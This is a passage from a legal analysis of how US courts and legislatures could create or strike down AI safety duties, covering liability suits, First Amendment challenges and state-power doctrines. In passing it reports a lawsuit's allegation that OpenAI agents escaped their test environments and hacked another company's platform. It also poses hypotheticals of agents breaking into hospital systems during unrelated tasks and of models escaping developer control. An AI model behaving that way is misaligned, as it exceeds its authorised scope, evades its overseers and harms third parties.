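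Conway made this ruling early in the case, assuming that everything Garcia alleged was true. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and Florida's supreme court has the last word on Florida liability law. Character.AI settled the case, along with four others, in January 2026, so no jury reached a verdict and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Legislators could copy the idea in *Garcia*, but it is not yet a settled rule.

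Conway's ruling would also have to be stretched somewhat to cover the dangers that SB 53 addresses. Missing age checks are a defect in the app around the model, but when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the defect is in the model's own behaviour. The victims may never have used the model, and Conway did not have to decide whether a developer is liable to such people.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous products. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue. States could keep or pass stronger rules.

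The bill resembles codification because it would write into statute an approach that judges had only begun to take. It goes well beyond *Garcia*, since it does not limit liability to the parts of an app that surround the model's output. Congress would rely on its power over interstate commerce, so the statute would not depend on *Garcia* or on any state court's view of the common law. But Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley or someone else would then have to reintroduce it.

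### Suits asking courts to stop AI development

Four nonprofits have sued five AI companies to freeze development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the suit in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

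Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. It also quotes the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The limit on insurance matters for liability generally, because the prospect of damages deters a company only up to the amount it could pay.

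The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful or unfair business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated rounds
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
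- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that could slip out of their developers' control

The second theory is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms public health or interferes with the use of property. The nonprofits say AI agents do both.

To use the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources to deal with the threat. Their argument has support, since California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending money to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The remedy is harder to get, because California judges can decline a case under this law if it would require them to set complicated economic policy, and a freeze on frontier AI would very likely require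 that. Lawyers are sceptical that anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster, as the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* indicates. The claim about agents that hack computers looks the most promising of the five, since it concerns harm that the nonprofits say has already happened.

Public nuisance suits against manufacturers have had mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not extend to selling a legal product.

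No court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit by November 13, the day after they filed it. State governments are asking for similar orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT and wants the court to find that the company breached a duty of care to consumers, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In September, Florida also requested an order that would let OpenAI build new models only under outside supervision. The judge had not decided on that request by mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

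If the nonprofits won, the judge's order would bind only the companies in the case. California courts treat a decision as precedent only if an appeals court or the state supreme court publishes it. Once that happened, a legislature could copy the rule into a statute, such as "no developer may deploy a model that can escape its control", and the statute would still apply if the courts later dropped the rule.

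The legislature could just as easily undo the win. Both of the nonprofits' theories rest on California statutes, including nuisance, which the state's civil code has defined since 1872. The same code provides that nothing done under the express authority of a statute is a nuisance. SB 53 does not authorise anyone to build dangerous models, and its clause on existing remedies should stop the companies from arguing that it replaced other law, but the legislature could write a later statute differently.

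### A duty of care, copied and then abandoned

State courts sometimes reverse themselves on who may sue. In 1979 California's highest court let accident victims sue the other driver's insurer for handling their claims unfairly, and in 1988 it overruled that decision. The legislature tried to restore a version of the right in 1999, but voters rejected it in a referendum the next year.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records in Maine while working on an unrelated task, causing a patient to get the wrong dose of a drug. In 2028 Maine's highest court rules that developers owe reasonable care to anyone their models could foreseeably injure, including people who never used them. In 2030 the legislature enacts that rule. The statute says a developer "shall take reasonable care to prevent its models from injuring people" and lets anyone injured by a breach sue for damages. In 2034,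 with new judges, the court overrules its 2028 decision and holds that developers owe no duty of care to people who never used their models.

A patient injured in 2035 could still sue, because the statute itself states both the duty and the right to damages, and it overrides the common law. Without the statute, the patient would have no claim for negligence against the developer.

A patient injured in 2029 whose case was still in court in 2034 would probably lose. Statutes usually apply only to events after they take effect, so this patient could rely only on the 2028 ruling, and courts usually apply an overruling to cases that are still open.

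The wording matters as much as the timing. If the 2030 statute had stated the duty but let only the attorney general enforce it, as the laws in California, New York and Illinois do for their safety rules, the state could seek a penalty in 2035 but the patient might get nothing. Akerman notes that it is unsettled whether private plaintiffs could use a breach of the Illinois law to support other claims. A clause like California's, which preserves existing remedies but doesn't create new ones, would not help the patient either, because by 2035 there would be no remedy left to preserve.

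Even the well-drafted statute leaves judges to decide what "reasonable care" means. The court that dropped the duty in 2034 could hold the next year that a developer takes reasonable care whenever it follows its own published framework. The legislature could guard against this by writing some specific requirements into the statute, for example that a developer must test, before releasing a model, whether it can break into other systems. A detailed list is harder to interpret narrowly, but it goes out of date faster than a general standard because AI changes quickly.

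Legislators who write a court-made duty into statute may also narrow it. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist who recognises, or should have recognised, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Therapists objected, and in 1985 the legislature limited their liability to cases where the patient had told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. AI developers would have at least as much reason to seek a narrower duty, and more money to lobby for it.

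## Could a court strike down AI safety requirements as violations of free speech?

A court could block some AI safety requirements, and the duty to publish a safety framework is the most exposed. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to write documents and share them with the public or the state, and the First Amendment protects a company's freedom to stay silent as well as its freedom to speak. Judges still uphold many rules that make businesses disclose facts about their products. But their rulings have become less predictable, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has filed several lawsuits that give judges a chance to be stricter. If the Supreme Court accepted xAI's arguments, no ordinary statute could reverse the ruling, because it would rest on the Constitution.

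### Compelled speech and the three tests

In 1977 the Supreme Court sided with George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness in New Hampshire who had covered up the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his licence plate. The Court held that freedom of speech includes the right not to speak. Companies have this right too. When California orders a developer to publish a document explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, lawyers call this compelled speech because the state is making the developer speak on a subject the state has chosen, even if the developer picks the words.

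Governments compel a lot of business speech, from ingredient lists to tobacco warnings, and many of these requirements are lawful. Whether a court upholds one often depends on which of three tests the judge applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the tests, two of which are named after Supreme Court cases.

| Test | When judges use it | What they ask | Usual result |
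|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | Does the state have a compelling interest? Is the law narrowly tailored to it? | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech, such as advertising | Is the state's interest substantial? Does the law directly advance it? Does it go further than necessary? | Some laws pass |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Facts that a business must disclose in commercial speech | Is the information purely factual and uncontroversial? Is the duty reasonably related to a substantial interest? Is it unjustified or unduly burdensome? | The law survives |

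In *Central Hudson*, New York had banned electric companies from advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest but held that the ban restricted more speech than necessary. In *Zauderer*, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose this, reasoning that requiring advertisers to add information intrudes on them much less than a ban does.

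A disclosure law is therefore most likely to survive if a judge regards the disclosure as commercial speech and its content as factual and uncontroversial. It has become harder to predict how courts will apply either category. In 2018 the Supreme Court considered a California law that required pregnancy centres, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The notice was accurate, but the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

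Companies have relied on that ruling in disputes unrelated to abortion, particularly in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and eight other western states. In 2019 the court upheld a Berkeley rule that shops must warn customers about carrying a phone in a pocket, because the warning did not force shops to take sides in a heated political controversy. It later rejected compulsory cancer warnings about a weedkiller and a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

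Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 come closest to AI safety. One blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech, misinformation and other categories listed by the state. The judges thought the state could probably make a company publish its existing policies, but not its opinions on such divisive subjects. The other ruling blocked a requirement that online services assess their products' risks to children and describe how they would reduce them. The judges applied strict scrutiny because businesses would have to "opine on" the danger of harmful content. A business writing an AI safety framework also has to assess the dangers of its own product.

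### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

The leading case on AI disclosure concerns California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must address twelve topics, including where the data came from, who owns it, roughly how much there is, when the company collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information, or synthetic (computer-generated) data. The law covers models released since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries, and OpenAI's is especially general, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

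xAI sued three days before the law took effect. Besides compelled speech, it argued that the law was too vague and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounted to taking its property without compensation. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law while the case went on.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) excerpts his order. He first decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. xAI objected that California's real aim was to root out biased data and so influence what models say. Bernal found nothing in the law to support this. The language about bias that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that backed the bill.

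Bernal then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, which would have favored the *Zauderer* test. But the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertisements, so he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He left the question of whether the law demanded more than necessary for later evidence.

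Bernal concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. He also rejected the vagueness argument for now, noting that xAI claimed not to know what "dataset" meant but had used the word with ease throughout its complaint. California avoided an injunction, but it may still have to prove that the summaries help consumers. A state would find it harder to prove that a safety framework helps consumers, because the framework mainly protects people who never buy the product.

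xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. Such decisions usually take months. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California and its supporters want *Zauderer*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, compares the summaries to an ingredient label in a brief supporting the state. It points out that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients when arguing that the data were trade secrets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief on California's side, from an institute that exists to defend free speech.

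xAI argues that *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that correct misleading advertising, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that limit in the Berkeley phone case, and a three-judge panel hearing the appeal would ordinarily have to follow the court's earlier decisions. According to Just Security, every federal appeals court to consider the question had extended *Zauderer* beyond advertising. xAI has more room to argue that the summaries are not commercial speech at all, since no precedent deals with AI training data.

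A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the safety laws in all three states, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The ruling would bind federal trial judges in California, but judges in New York and Illinois could disagree with it. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". Though his group had joined a brief against xAI, Bernal's order and the Berkeley precedent also support that estimate. No developer appears to have sued directly to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

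### Is building an AI model a form of expression?

Some safety duties have little to do with documents. A law might require developers to test whether a model can break into other computers, or forbid them to release one that can. These duties would also raise free speech questions if designing a model were a kind of speech.

xAI made that claim in April 2026 against a Colorado law that required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", for example when an employer uses AI to screen job applicants. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argues that the law would force it to alter its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's views on race. It calls developing a model an "expressive act", as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies,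 goes as far as to say that every stage of AI development involves protected editorial judgments. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, also argues that building a model is expression.

xAI relies on two Supreme Court decisions. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not make a website designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it indicated that social media companies are exercising editorial judgment when they choose which posts to show in their main feeds.

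The free speech argument has some force against Colorado's law. Developers deliberately choose how a chatbot should discuss race or politics, much as an editor would, and a state that penalised particular answers would be regulating opinions. The argument is much weaker against a duty to check whether a model can attack a power grid, because the state is concerned there with what the software does.

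Courts have distinguished between expression and function in ordinary software. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the law in question was aimed at the program's function. By the same reasoning, a state could require a developer to stop its model from escaping the developer's control while leaving the developer free to give the model any personality. Text that explains how to make a nerve agent is a harder case because the danger comes from the information itself. A state would have to defend a rule against such text under a stricter test, though preventing mass death is as compelling an interest as a state could have.

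*Moody* also supports the claim less than xAI suggests. The majority expressly left aside feeds that respond only to how users behave online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that the constitutional analysis might change if a company let an AI tool decide what to remove, because a human might not have made the choice. In *Garcia*, a case about a teenager's suicide, Judge Conway declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. In August 2026 a federal judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The *Garcia* and social media rulings are early or trial-level, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether designing an AI model is expression.

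xAI has had more success against a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for making fake nude images of real people. Legislators passed it in May 2026 by a combined 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Each violation carries a penalty of $500,000. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts speech because of its content. The company also calls the definition of "intimate part" too broad because it covers parts of the body that people routinely show in public, as Fortune (2026) reports.

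The trial judge refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) lists the judge's reasons, chiefly that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that the law would cause it irreparable harm. The judge did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. The law had passed almost unanimously, but a federal appeals court put it on hold after xAI appealed, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

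The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff told MPR News (2026) that a law against AI-generated intimate images is probably much easier to defend than California's law on election deepfakes, which a court blocked. Unlike pictures, software that breaks into a hospital's network is not a familiar form of expression, so even a final win for xAI in Minnesota would be weak evidence that courts would strike down rules on hacking or loss of control.

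### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

Of the duties in the three state laws, publishing a safety framework is the hardest to defend. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, which is largely a matter of judgment, and experts disagree about how likely AI catastrophes are. California also defines what counts as a catastrophe, so a developer that thinks the idea is exaggerated must still describe its product in the state's terms. xAI could compare this duty to the one at issue in the Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling on risks to children.

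Customers can't buy the models that a company uses only internally, so it is difficult to describe the part of a framework about those models as commercial speech. If a judge applied strict scrutiny, California would have a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would have to explain why it could not get the same information privately.

California has good arguments on other points. A framework is the developer's own policy in its own words, and the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state may require a company to publish its existing policies. The developer may write that it considers the risk small, and may redact trade secrets. The burden also looks modest, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published such frameworks before any state required them. A judge might well uphold most of the duty under *Central Hudson*, though the parts on risk assessment and internal models would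 remain vulnerable.

A requirement to report incidents privately to the government is safer from a free speech challenge, at least if the report covers only what happened and when. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants routinely file such reports. In its challenge to AB 2013, xAI stresses the difference between reporting to the government and disclosing to the public, which would make it awkward for the company to argue that incident reports are just as intrusive. But in Colorado it objected to both.

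A reporting requirement can face strict scrutiny even if the reports are confidential, though. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit rejected a requirement for reports on risks to children, which would have gone to the state in confidence. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the reports called for opinions. Most incidents reportable under SB 53 are events, but reporting that a model's deception has raised the risk of catastrophe requires more judgment, so a company could more plausibly object to that requirement.

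The Supreme Court may soon consider free-speech limits on the reports that regulators require. Oregon makes drug companies explain certain price increases to a state agency, which publishes most of what it receives. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law in 2025, and the industry has asked the justices to decide how strictly judges should review a "government reporting requirement", according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026). xAI filed a brief in the case. On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government for its view, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. Morgan (2026), who hopes the justices will reverse the Ninth Circuit, notes in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that they do this for only about a dozen petitions a year. Oregon requires a written explanation of a business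 decision, so a narrow ruling against its law could leave requirements for factual incident reports intact, though a broad one might not.

An audit requirement is the least exposed to a free speech challenge. Illinois requires a developer to open its records to an independent auditor, who writes the conclusions. This regulates what the developer does more than what it says. A developer could still object that the inspection invades its privacy or endangers its trade secrets, but those are not free speech claims.

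A court is more likely to strike down a law that makes a developer publish an unfavourable judgment of itself. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not make companies declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that fund armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The companies still had to investigate and report where their minerals came from. A state could similarly require an audit and let the auditor or a regulator publish the findings.

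### Why a statute could not preserve *Zauderer*

In *Moody*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote, "I think we should reconsider *Zauderer* and its progeny" (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024). *Zauderer* is the most lenient of the three tests. The case included challenges to Texas and Florida laws that made platforms explain to users why they had removed a post. Thomas agreed to apply *Zauderer* to those challenges because the lower courts had used it and the companies had not contested it on appeal. But he doubted that forcing a business to speak is much less serious than silencing it, a doubt he had first expressed in 2010.

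No majority has adopted this view, as AEI's *Social Media Platforms and Justice Thomas’s Tenacity on Compelled Disclosures* (2024) notes. The Court has since declined to hear a case about graphic cigarette warnings that would have let it narrow *Zauderer*. The prospect is worth taking seriously mainly because lower courts have already become more cautious about the test, as Bernal's order shows.

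The passage resembles Thomas's concurrence in *Dobbs*, but the two sets of precedents affect legislatures in opposite ways. Overturning the rulings he questioned in *Dobbs* would give legislatures more freedom, including the freedom to protect same-sex marriage by statute. Overturning *Zauderer*, which lets the state require businesses to disclose facts, would give businesses a stronger constitutional right to refuse and leave legislatures with less freedom.

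If the Court overruled *Zauderer*, Congress could not restore the old test by statute. Judges would not follow a statute that said "Courts shall uphold any law requiring a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information, if the law is reasonably related to a substantial interest." The test determines when a disclosure law violates the Constitution, and only the Supreme Court or an amendment can change that. The Court rejected similar attempts by Congress in *Dickerson* and *Boerne*. A state could not keep the old test for its own laws either, because the First Amendment binds the states.

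California would have to defend SB 53 under *Central Hudson* or strict scrutiny, but could still enforce it if it satisfied the test. Both tests depend heavily on evidence. Legislators can help by holding hearings and recording incidents in which public information about a model would have prevented harm. That evidence would not change the test, but it might give a law enough support to satisfy it.

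### Drafting laws that can survive

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments, to tie each disclosure to a product and its development or use, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. For example, legislators could replace "explain whether your model poses a catastrophic risk" with "list the safety tests you ran on this model, the date of each, who ran it, and the result". A buyer could use that list to compare models, and a developer could complete it without conceding that its model was dangerous.

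The list would tell the public less than a framework does. A company could report accurate results from easy tests, and readers would not learn what result would have led it to cancel a release. Legislators could keep some of that information by requiring companies to publish the facts and send their risk assessments to an auditor or a regulator. That would reduce the free speech problem but not remove it, since the Ninth Circuit has rejected requirements to state opinions even in confidential reports.

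Sponsors can also prepare for a partial loss. A severability clause like the one in the Respect for Marriage Act could keep the duty to report incidents in force if a judge blocked the duty to publish a framework. The duties would be easier to separate if each had its own section and stated purpose. Sponsors should also be careful about how they promote the bill. xAI relied on a supporter's remark about biased data, and Judge Bernal gave it little weight partly because no legislator had made it.

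Legislators could also regulate conduct directly. A law that requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to be able to shut it down, does not compel a published statement. The shutdown duty in the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed would probably have been easier to defend on free speech grounds than SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework. Disclosure rules can be more vulnerable under the First Amendment, though legislators often choose them because they seem milder. The claim that building a model is expression would, if accepted, extend the same protection to conduct.

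Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that if a court strikes down a badly drafted law, the ruling may become a precedent for striking down better ones. The 2018 decision about pregnancy centres has already made it harder to defend warnings about weedkiller.

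## Could a court undo them on grounds of state power, agency power or presidential control?

Courts could also block AI safety requirements for reasons unrelated to speech. A judge might decide that a state has interfered with trade between states, that a federal agency has claimed more power than Congress gave it, or that Congress has wrongly protected a regulator from dismissal by the President. Congress could usually pass another statute to restore a safety duty struck down over interstate trade or agency power. It could not restore a regulator's independence that way, because the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that Congress cannot limit the President's power to dismiss such officials.

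### State laws and interstate trade

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Judges have inferred from this a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even where Congress has passed no law. States generally may not favour local businesses over outsiders. They also may not burden interstate trade too heavily, even with a rule that treats everyone alike. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona, so that the crates would carry the state's name, rather than at its plant 31 miles away in California. The grower would have had to build a new plant costing about $200,000. The Supreme Court sided with the grower and held that an even-handed law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits.

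The Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California bans the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever the farm is, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers argued that the ban in effect let California regulate farms in Iowa. No justice accepted that effects on farms in other states are enough alone to void a law. The Court upheld the dismissal of the case by only five to four, because four justices wanted a lower court to reconsider whether the burden on trade was too heavy. The decision narrowed the doctrine by rejecting a blanket rule against even-handed laws that affect people elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that companies that choose to sell in several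 states must normally obey the laws of each.

Six justices kept the *Pike* test, though. The other three, all in the majority, thought judges had no way to weigh the welfare of pigs against farmers' costs. Five justices thought the producers had described a substantial burden. Denning (2023), in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, calls the result a "tangle of majority and plurality opinions".

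The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would probably survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. They treat local and outside developers alike, and publishing a framework costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little. New York also copied most of California's definitions, so one set of documents will largely serve both states. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that state AI laws rarely burden trade enough to fail. In the 1990s a federal judge blocked a New York law on adult material online because publishers could not tell where their readers were. The essay argues that this reasoning is out of date because companies can now identify a user's state and adjust the product.

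This argument fits some AI laws better than others. A company can switch off a chatbot feature in Illinois, but it cannot train a separate model for each state, so an Illinois limit on how developers train models would in practice apply to the whole country. The pork producers made much the same complaint and lost, so that complaint alone would not be enough. A challenge would be stronger if two states made demands that no single model could meet, or if one state's rule kept a model off the market everywhere.

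xAI made a slightly different argument against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. As JURIST reports, xAI objected that the law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, even if the whole interaction took place in another state. In the pork case, the Court left room for a challenge to a law that directly regulates transactions with no connection to the state. Legislators can avoid most of this risk by limiting their duties to developers that offer a model to people in the state.

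### The AI Litigation Task Force

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a group to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Attorney General's memo setting it up, makes such challenges the group's "sole responsibility". It lists three theories: that state laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce", that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are "otherwise unlawful". Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. (The department formed another AI task force in November 2026, but Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes its job as coordinating enforcement against misuse.)

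The executive order does not by itself displace any state law. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must first identify a law and refer it, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must agree to block the law. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, but had not done so by late April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026).

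So far the department has made little use of the commerce theory. When it joined xAI's suit against Colorado on April 24, it argued instead that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by pushing developers to discriminate to avoid unequal outcomes. Cooper and colleagues point out that its complaint did not mention effects on other states. In August it filed a statement in xAI's case against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. The department warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry but took no side on whether to suspend the ban, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. It does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

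A lawsuit can lead to a change in a law without a ruling, however. Colorado agreed not to enforce its law against xAI while the company's request for an injunction was pending, and by July 2026 it had revised the law. The federal suit may not have been the only cause, since the governor and the attorney general already had doubts about the original version.

The preemption theory depends mostly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which an AI company could be deceiving customers if it secretly steered its system's answers towards an ideological goal. The commission reasoned that federal law overrides any state law requiring such steering. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC Act, which contains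 the ban, does not expressly preempt state law. The FTC would therefore have to show that companies could not obey both laws, or that the state law stood in the way of the federal law's purpose. No court had tested the theory. The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the commission to withdraw the statement and argues that the commission cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left alone.

Even if judges accepted the theory, it would have little effect on AI safety requirements. A developer that publishes its safety framework or reports an incident is not deceiving anyone. A law that made chatbots refuse to explain how to build a nerve agent would change their answers, but an open refusal is hard to call deceptive.

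### Congress has the last word on interstate trade

For 75 years the Supreme Court did not treat insurance as interstate commerce, so states regulated and taxed insurers freely. In 1944 the justices allowed a federal price-fixing case against nearly 200 fire insurance companies, holding that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce. That put the state laws in doubt, because the dormant Commerce Clause now seemed to apply to them. Congress responded in March 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which left regulation and taxation of insurance to the states and provided that the silence of Congress "shall not be construed to impose any barrier" to state laws.

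Prudential, a New Jersey company, tested the Act. South Carolina taxed insurers from other states 3 percent of the premiums they collected there and had no similar tax on its own companies. Prudential's tax for 1944 was $19,676.94. The company argued that the tax plainly discriminated against interstate commerce and that Congress had no power to allow it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Prudential Insurance Co. v. Benjamin* (1946). It reasoned that the Commerce Clause gives power to Congress and does not limit it, so Congress may consent to state laws that courts would otherwise strike down. Open Casebook's *Prudential Insurance v. Benjamin*, a set of teaching notes, calls the opinion "inscrutable" but still the best authority for the point.

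This makes the dormant Commerce Clause unusual. Congress normally cannot pass an ordinary statute to authorize a rule that the Court has held unconstitutional. Under this doctrine it can, because the judges are protecting a power that belongs to Congress, and Congress can use that power to approve the rule.

Congress has used the Full Faith and Credit Clause both to let states refuse to recognise same-sex marriages and to require recognition. It can likewise use its commerce power either to allow or to block state laws, and much more case law supports this. The two clauses may overlap. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in the pork case that laws like California's may also raise full faith and credit questions, according to the Federalist Society.

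If Congress passes a federal AI law, it can protect state laws with a savings clause, a provision that leaves state law in force. A clause that reads "nothing in this Act preempts state law" prevents the federal Act from displacing state laws but does not exempt them from the dormant Commerce Clause. Florida cited a savings clause in federal banking law to defend a state law that kept out-of-state banking companies out of its investment advice business, but the Supreme Court held in 1980 that the clause did not authorise Florida to discriminate. Congress has to make its consent unmistakable, for example by writing "States may regulate the safety of AI models even where this burdens interstate commerce." The bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, but that alone might not shield those laws from a dormant Commerce Clause challenge.

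Even a clear clause could not defeat a free speech challenge. In *Benjamin* the justices said that Congress and the states, even acting together, cannot do what the Constitution forbids every level of government to do. That includes violating the First Amendment or the guarantee of equal protection. Alabama, much like South Carolina, taxed out-of-state insurers more heavily than its own. In 1985 the Court held that Alabama's tax could violate equal protection and that the McCarran-Ferguson Act was no defence. Colorado would have had the same problem with the Justice Department's suit.

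| Objection to a state AI law | Who has raised it | Could Congress rescue the law? |
|---|---|---|
| It burdens interstate commerce | xAI, against Colorado | Yes, by clearly consenting to it |
| Existing federal law preempts it | The FTC, against Colorado | Yes, by changing the federal law |
| It violates equal protection | xAI and the Justice Department, against Colorado | No |
| It violates free speech | xAI, against California, Colorado and Minnesota | No |
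| It is too vague | xAI, against California and Colorado | No, but the state could rewrite it |

Congress can also use its commerce power to restrict the states. For example, a House draft would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

### Power over AI and power over marriage

If the Supreme Court held that states could not regulate the training of AI models, Congress could impose the same duties itself. Companies sell access to models in every state and buy chips and electricity on national markets, so regulating them is an ordinary use of Congress's power over interstate commerce. That power probably also covers models that a developer uses only internally. In 1942 the Court let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the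 same would affect the national price. An internal model that writes a large company's software has a more obvious effect on the market than one farmer's wheat.

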